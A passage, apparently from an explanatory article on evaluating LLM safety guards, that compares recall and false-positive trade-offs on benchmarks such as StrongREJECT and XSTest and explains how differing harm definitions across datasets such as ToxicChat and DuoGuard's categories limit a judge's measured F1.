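| StrongREJECT | 98.4% | 99.7% | 1.3 |
| HarmBench | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.8 |

Recall rose on all nine test sets, which is good evidence that the guard didn't just learn the peculiarities of its training prompts. The harmful training prompts all came from WildJailbreak, which isn't one of the nine. The average gain was about 10 points, but it would be 6.8 without S-Eval. Three of the sets had almost no room for improvement.

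Recall doesn't count false positives, and an increase in them could cancel out the gain. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and a guard's recall rises from 91.6% to 99.4%, as on OpenAI Moderation. The guard then catches 23 more harmful prompts. If its false positive rate also rises, from 10% to 15%, it wrongly flags 35 more harmless prompts, and its F1 falls slightly, from 85.3% to 84.8%.

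Tests on harmless prompts offer some reassurance here. DARWIN-Guard let through at least as many as Qwen3Guard on all eight sets of them. On XSTest, for example, it let through 97.6%. But most of these sets contain ordinary questions, which are easier to recognise as harmless than the borderline cases in a moderation dataset. F1 on OpenAI Moderation and WildGuard, which also contain harmless prompts, would have been a stricter test.

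### When two tests define harm differently

A judge's scores vary between test sets partly because the people who built the sets had different policies in mind. A judge that follows one policy perfectly will have some of its answers counted as wrong under another.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, 300 of them labelled harmful, and a judge was trained on a different policy, which forbids requests for specialised medical advice but doesn't cover insults. If 60 of the harmful prompts are insults and 40 of the harmless ones ask for medical advice, a judge that applies its policy without error flags 240 harmful prompts and 40 harmless ones. Its precision is 86%, recall 80% and F1 83%. More adversarial rounds under the same policy can't raise the F1, because the judge already makes no mistakes under that policy.

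The real sets differ in similar ways. Lin and colleagues based ToxicChat's definition of toxicity on earlier research on offensive language, then added jailbreaks after noticing them during labelling. Deng and colleagues sort harm into 12 categories, including privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice. A rude message with no harmful aim could count as harmful under the ToxicChat definition but fit none of those three categories. A polite request for pirated software would fall under intellectual property without being offensive.

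Ilin and colleagues suspect that a mismatch of this kind caused their poor result on OpenAI Moderation, which they think covers more types of harm than their training data. If they are right, the judge should have low recall on the missing types. The judge may instead be flagging things that OpenAI's annotators considered acceptable, which would lower precision. The paper reports neither figure for this set. Recall for each category and a sample of the false alarms would show which explanation is right.

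Differing definitions also make it risky to combine datasets, because "not toxic" in one may not mean "safe" in another. To address this problem in their seeds, Deng and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.1 to check the comments that Jigsaw's annotators had marked as non-toxic, and kept only the 82,254 that it also classified as safe. From a collection of Reddit posts labeled "suicidal" or "non-suicidal", they discarded every non-suicidal post, since it could be harmful in some other way.

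Recording the type of harm makes a judge easier to adapt. DuoGuard's judge gives a separate probability for each of its 12 categories, so a developer whose policy allows requests for specialised advice could ignore that category without retraining the judge. But to add a category the judge never learned, the developer needs labelled examples and more training.
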